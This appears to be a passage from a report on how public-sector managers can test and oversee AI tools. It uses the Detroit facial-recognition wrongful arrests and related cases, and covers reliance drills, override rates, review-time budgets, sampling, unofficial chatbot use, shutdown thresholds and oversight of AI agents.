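Detroit's detectives did have a warning, printed on the document in front of them. In January 2020, police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Ben Green uses the case as an example of blame falling on the investigators.

The Michigan State Police ran a face search on a blurred still from the shop's camera, and the software returned Williams's old driving-licence photo. The sheet they sent to Detroit stated that the result was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police then showed six photos, including his, to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had not been in the shop at the time and had only watched the same video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

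The line-up added little independent evidence to the software's match. If the thief isn't in the collection that the software searches, the software still finds a lookalike. A witness who compares that lookalike with five other people will tend to choose the lookalike, and the detective then has two results that agree because both depend on the same resemblance.

Detroit police had also arrested Michael Oliver in 2019, although his arms had tattoos that the man in the video lacked. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the victim had not described a pregnant woman. Prosecutors dropped the cases against Williams, Oliver and Woodruff.

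In September 2019, between the first two arrests, the city had limited facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions. That limit would have barred the search for a watch thief, but it still allowed searches in carjacking cases. By the time detectives arrested Woodruff, their managers knew of two wrongful arrests and had restricted the crimes for which detectives could use the software, but had not fixed how detectives confirmed a match.

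Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of rules that a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a result followed directly by a line-up.
- They may not put a person in a line-up on the strength of a facial recognition lead alone, and need independent, reliable evidence first.
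- When they seek an arrest warrant, they must disclose weaknesses in the search, such as a poor-quality image.
- Officers must receive training on the risks, including higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The second rule addresses the cause of the mistake. It requires evidence from another source, such as a phone record that places the suspect near the shop, so it doesn't depend on a detective having doubts. The settlement is less demanding about detectives' skill, since it requires training but no test of how often they reject a wrong face.

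### Where each error could have stopped

| | West Midlands | Dutch tax authority | Detroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator knew | Allegedly, that the information came from an AI search | That the score was high, but not why | That the match was only a lead |
| What managers knew | By 1 December, that the match was false; the chief apparently didn't know about Copilot | From 2017, that their lawyer thought the fraud team had acted wrongly | Before the 2023 arrest, that two earlier matches had led to wrongful arrests |
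| Who could most easily have caught the error | Whoever wrote or checked the report | Those who chose the model's factors | The detective, by looking for independent evidence |
| Who exposed it | Journalists, MPs and inspectors | Parents, their lawyers, journalists and MPs | The people arrested and their lawyers |
| What changed | Copilot switched off; new national guidance recommended | Compensation and a public register | Rules on line-ups and arrests that a court can enforce |

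Supporters of trained discretion can point to Birmingham and Detroit, where an attentive official with ordinary skills could have stopped the error. The Dutch case better supports the argument for institutional oversight, because only someone who could see the model's factors could have known that they included citizenship. None of the three cases supports or refutes the argument for rarely overriding an accurate system, because nobody had shown that these systems were accurate at the task. A Copilot search, for example, had no known error rate for football fixtures.

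In all three organisations, somebody had information that should have stopped the process, but the process continued for different reasons. In Birmingham, the facts about Copilot did not reach the chief constable in time. The Dutch memo reached managers, who did not act on it. Detroit's detectives could read the warning on the sheet and still treat a line-up as confirmation. Telling staff to speak up might have helped in Birmingham, but in the Dutch case Palmen did speak up. Detroit needed a rule about what detectives must find before they go further.

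### The errors that people catch

These cases can't show how often managers or operators catch errors, because each became public only after everyone had missed an error. Suppose one office receives 1,000 wrong outputs in a year and catches 95% of them, while another receives 100 and catches half. Both miss 50 and might produce the same scandal, although the first has far better checks.

Errors that someone catches seldom make the news unless they are funny. TechSpot describes an AI-drafted police report in Utah that claimed an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the sound of a Disney film. Someone noticed the error before submitting the report. A wrong car colour in a draft would be harder to notice, and the press would not cover its correction.

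The cases also can't show what would have happened without the error. West Midlands Police had credible intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves", and there had been real disorder in Amsterdam, so an accurate report might have led to the same ban. The false claims are still important, because the Home Affairs Committee notes that events in Amsterdam were the "tipping point" for the police.

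To estimate a detection rate for West Midlands, an investigator would need every Copilot answer that staff received in their intelligence work, including those they checked and rejected. The force did not keep the notes of its call with the Dutch police, so it may not have kept these answers either.

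## How managers can test and control the use of a system

A manager who wants to know how many errors staff catch has to collect the evidence before anything goes wrong, which West Midlands Police had not done. The most direct way is to introduce some errors on purpose and count how many the staff catch.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

Managers can place seeded test cases, which have known wrong outputs, among ordinary work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call this kind of exercise a "reliance drill". They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to find out which staff fall for them. In one of their examples, doctors use a language model to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts,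 the email system blocks it and the doctor learns of the mistake at once.

Such errors are easy to make in generated text. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to give a convincing false answer to a medical exam question about an unusual heart sound, and it did. For a risk score, a manager would more likely alter a copy of an old file, for instance by attaching another person's record.

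Hunter and colleagues count someone as over-reliant only if that person would have done better alone. To test for this, a manager should give some officials the same cases as colleagues who use the system, but without its output. If those officials also get the cases wrong, the problem is in the files or the rules, and telling staff to trust the software less won't help.

Suppose a benefits office handles 20,000 outputs a year from a system that is 95% accurate, so about 1,000 are wrong. The manager plants 100 more errors over the year, and officers catch 60. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true detection rate is probably between about 50% and 69%. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, officers are probably missing between 310 and 500 real errors a year. Managers can make that assumption more likely to hold by basing the planted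 errors on mistakes the system has already made.

If the officers catch 68 of 100 errors the following year, the improvement could easily be luck. Results for individuals are even less reliable: an officer who catches six errors out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the test is a poor basis for discipline. At a rate of one in a thousand, this office would have only 20 tests a year.

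The manager must also include correct outputs, as in a training test. If the system is 95% accurate, officers who catch 60% of its errors improve decisions only if they override fewer than about 3% of its correct outputs.

The evidence for drills is thin. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results, so drills are better justified as a way to measure the problem than as a cure for it. They also expect side effects, since drills may make staff anxious or lead them to reject good advice or switch to chatbots that nobody monitors. If one person misses an error, they would begin with a warning. If many people do, they would consider changing the process or removing the system. They would keep a drill in a training environment if managers can't be sure of stopping a planted error before it hurts someone. Drills for much custody and child-protection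 work probably belong there.

### What the override rate leaves out

Most offices will plant few errors, and managers will be tempted to watch the override rate instead, because the software records it automatically. With accuracy a, detection rate d and wrongful override rate f, the override rate is

(1 − a)d + af.

Very different values of d and f can produce the same result. Here are two teams that each handle 1,000 cases with a system that is 95% accurate:

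| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right outputs overridden | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Change in correct decisions | 30 more | 40 fewer |

Review time is the quickest measure to add. If a third of reviews end before anyone could have opened the file, officers are approving outputs without checking it. The manager should look at the shortest reviews rather than the average, which rises whenever someone leaves a case open. However, a long review doesn't prove that the officer was careful.

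Managers can track how often decisions that followed the system were later reversed. This measure includes only the errors that somebody found, so it is more useful for benefit payments, where a claimant complains within weeks, than for child-protection reports, where nobody may notice that a caseworker wrongly closed one.

Appeals have a similar bias, because a person who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to appeal. People who are ill or don't speak the language may not appeal even when they wrongly lose one. Managers can still learn from comparing how often appeals succeed after officers followed the system and after they overrode it.

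Comparisons between teams help most when the teams receive similar cases. If one team overrides 2% of outputs and another 12%, a supervisor should read files from both before deciding which has the problem. The manager should also compare groups of claimants, and count overrides that make the outcome harsher separately from those that make it more lenient. An office can have the same override rate for two ethnic groups while correcting mostly harsh outputs for one and mostly lenient outputs for the other.

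The case for reading these figures together rests on arithmetic rather than on trials with managers who did so. Few governments could supply much data for such a trial. The OECD found that only 10 of 36 member countries reported any study of the financial or other effects of a government AI system, although half said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings. Eleven countries audited systems after deployment, and eight let citizens give feedback or complain. These answers cover 2023 and 2024, so some countries may have improved since. But the OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* (2026), which reviews official guidelines from 14 countries, also concludes that few governments systematically measure performance, impact or compliance.

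### How many minutes each review gets

A manager can work out whether officers have time for careful review before promising it. Suppose a benefits office has eight officers, each with five hours a day left for reviews after meetings, breaks and phone calls. Together they have 2,400 minutes, so if the system flags 600 claims a day, they can spend an average of four minutes on each.

The manager should then time a review. If it takes four minutes to read the file, three to check one fact against another record and two to write a short note, a review takes nine minutes. Six hundred reviews would take 5,400 minutes and need 18 officers. The existing eight can properly review 266 claims a day, and fewer when someone is off sick.

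The office could hire ten more people or have the system flag fewer claims. It could also give the full nine minutes to the 200 claims in which an officer might stop someone's payments, leaving 90 seconds for each of the other 400. That split might be a sensible use of staff, but the office shouldn't then tell a court that an official had considered all 600.

Staff often have to oversee a system on top of a full job. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six officials from six German agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025). Some of the officials said that colleagues with very heavy workloads saw supervising imperfect digital tools as a burden. Six people can't represent German government, but the complaint is plausible in an office where staff have four minutes per claim.

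No trial has established how many minutes staff need to review a case. A manager could time experienced staff on old cases with known answers, then plant errors to check whether staff still catch them as often at that pace.

### Letting the system withhold an output

Managers can also save attention by having the system show its output only when it is fairly certain and leaving the other cases to officials. Designers usually assume that people who see no output will decide as they would have without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians.

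The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. About half the clinicians saw all the system's predictions. For the others, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

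These are the results for the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld, nearly all of them wrong:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the system showed no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work seemed less affected, but that comparison was exploratory, and these clinicians also tended to be older and were more often physicians.

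The overall difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Tiredness may explain part of that increase, because the cases without AI always came first. But the test also made the method look better than it is, because the researchers knew the right answers and could withhold every error. A real system can withhold only low-confidence outputs, so it will still show errors made with high confidence.

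A child-protection office should be especially wary of withheld scores, because a caseworker could read a blank as "no concern". It would be safer to show why there is no score, for example that the family has recently moved and has few records. The manager should also compare how staff handle cases with blank scores with how they handle similar cases when the system is off. Staff also need time for withheld cases. If the benefits office's system withheld 60 outputs a day and each of those claims took 20 minutes, they would take up half of the office's 2,400 minutes.

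### Supervisors' samples and outside panels

Planted errors test the operators, but a manager also needs someone to check a random sample of real cases to find out how often the system itself is wrong. Police call this dip sampling. *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, recommends it along with routine logging and a named person who is accountable for each tool. The principles behind the guidance, which CENTRIC developed with police practitioners and experts in law, ethics and industry, are professional advice and do not come from trials.

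A small sample can easily miss errors. If 2% of the decisions in which officers followed the system are wrong, a supervisor who checks a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of finding no errors. With a sample of 150, the chance is about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a supervisor finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n.

The supervisor should read the file and decide before looking at the system's output or the officer's note. Reviewing 200 cases a month at nine minutes each would take 30 hours, which the manager has to include in the staffing calculation.

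The main argument for using outside reviewers is that supervisors may share the habits of the people they check. CENTRIC wants at least some reviewers to be independent of the managers who bought and use the tool, and to have enough technical knowledge to question it. If a force can't publish details for security reasons, it should find independent assessors with the right clearance.

CENTRIC also gives an example of outside scrutiny that worked. The Metropolitan Police used a database called the Gangs Violence Matrix to assess the risk posed by people the force linked to gangs. The ICO accepted the database's purpose but found that the force had used it unlawfully and more widely than necessary. After the ICO issued an enforcement notice, the force removed hundreds of people from the database and eventually scrapped it. An advisory panel can't compel a force to act as the ICO could, but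 it could at least publish its questions and the force's answers.

### Chatbots that nobody approved

None of these checks covers a tool that managers don't know about. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research service, draws on 31 interviews held in 2025 across eight administrations, including the city of Copenhagen and Italy's social security institute. It found that staff commonly switched between official tools and commercial chatbots, depending on which was more convenient. Some places had no official tool, so staff used personal accounts.

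The staff had understandable reasons. They used chatbots to draft emails, summarise long documents and meet deadlines, and complained that the official tools could do less. Rules on commercial chatbots were often missing or unclear. Many staff knew the risks and set their own limits, such as using a chatbot only for harmless tasks, but managers can't inspect limits that staff keep to themselves.

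*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) describes more worrying behaviour in British councils. It draws on interviews with 17 people who work on public-sector AI, some of whom said that council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting in sensitive case notes. One said that a council's traffic to ChatGPT included well over a thousand users a month. That figure doesn't show how many of them entered case notes, and neither study can establish how common the practice is across government.

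Staff can get around a ban on unofficial AI tools by using their own phones. Providing an approved tool that is nearly as good as the commercial ones is more likely to work, and it leaves records that a supervisor can sample. It won't be enough by itself, since Mikalef and colleagues found unofficial use even where official tools existed. A manager could also run an anonymous survey about which tools people use and what for, and promise not to punish anyone for the answers. Network records show visits to a chatbot's website from office computers, but usually not whether a paragraph in a case file came from it.

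### What managers tell staff, and what staff can tell managers

Managers also influence how much discretion officials have through how they talk about a system. *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels, 2021) compares police in Berlin and Amsterdam, who used similar software to predict where crimes were likely. It describes an "algorithmic cage" in Berlin, with more control from above, and an "algorithmic colleague" in Amsterdam, which left room for professional judgement. It attributes the difference to social norms and to how people in each force understood the software.

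A comparison of two cities can't show which approach prevents more crime, but it is a reason to look beyond the written policy. A policy may let officers ignore a prediction while their team leader asks every morning why they didn't patrol the marked streets. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides that the rules allowed. Senior managers should ask operators what happens when they disagree with the system, and check whether they lose out on any performance target for doing so.

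An operator may also object to the system as a whole. An override corrects only one case, and Allegheny's staff corrected many without anyone finding the glitch that caused the errors. CENTRIC advises forces to make sure users know how to report anomalies and when to escalate them. It also advises forces to report errors to the supplier through a formal process, so that the force can see for itself how large a problem is.

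A reporting form doesn't protect the employee who fills it in. It would help if the manager who chose the tool neither judged the complaint nor wrote the employee's appraisal, and if someone had to reply in writing by a set date. Managers at the Dutch tax authority were able to ignore Sandra Palmen's warning. Ignoring a warning would be harder if unanswered complaints went automatically to an outside body. The evidence for such protections comes from scandals like this one, which can't show how many complaints are mistaken.

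### When to switch a tool off

Managers should decide in advance what would make them suspend the tool, because those who have promised savings will find reasons to wait for more data. CENTRIC recommends shutdown procedures and a record of who can pause or stop a deployment, but each force has to set its own conditions for suspending the tool.

Suppose the benefits office approved its system at 95% accuracy, and supervisors check 200 random outputs a month. They should expect about ten errors. If the office pauses the system whenever they find 17 or more, a system that is still 95% accurate will be paused by chance about one month in 40. If accuracy falls to 90%, each monthly check will have about a four in five chance of triggering a pause. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. The office may want a separate threshold for smaller groups, such as recent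 arrivals.

Managers should stop using the tool immediately after some events, such as a single wrongful arrest or finding that the system has been reading the wrong database. The rule for stopping should also cover what staff will do in the meantime, because an office can't in practice switch the system off if it has lost the people who could work without it. CENTRIC points out that not using a tool also carries risks, and recommends recording them in the same risk register.

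After managers pause a system, someone has to review past decisions. The logs should show which cases the faulty version affected, so that the office can contact the people involved instead of waiting for them to appeal.

### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching a database, comparing two records, writing a letter and updating the file. If an agent handled the office's 600 daily claims and took 40 steps on each, it would take 24,000 steps a day. With 2,400 minutes between them, the eight officers would have six seconds to check each step. Even if each step were 99.9% reliable and errors were independent, about 4% of the claims would contain at least one error.

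The final letter may look perfect even if the agent skipped a search or opened the wrong person's record, so reading only the letter is quicker but can miss these errors.

The usual way of approving software doesn't fit agents well either. Officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues said that project teams go to the data protection or security unit when they start a project, add a feature or use a new kind of data, but that agencies generally don't treat oversight as continuing after approval. Relations between the teams and these units were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before the unit saw them. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents act too often for a separate unit to keep up, so the departments that use them must do much of the daily supervision, with central coordination and independent audits. Their argument draws on the literature and officials' experience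 of earlier digital projects, and they did not observe agents at work in an agency.

In a benefits office, this would mean limiting what the agent may do rather than approving each step. The agent could read records freely but would need an officer's approval to stop a payment or send a letter. The software would log every step, and a supervisor would replay a random sample of cases from start to finish. The manager could also plant errors, such as another claimant's payslip in the file, and check whether the agent or the approving officer flags the wrong name.
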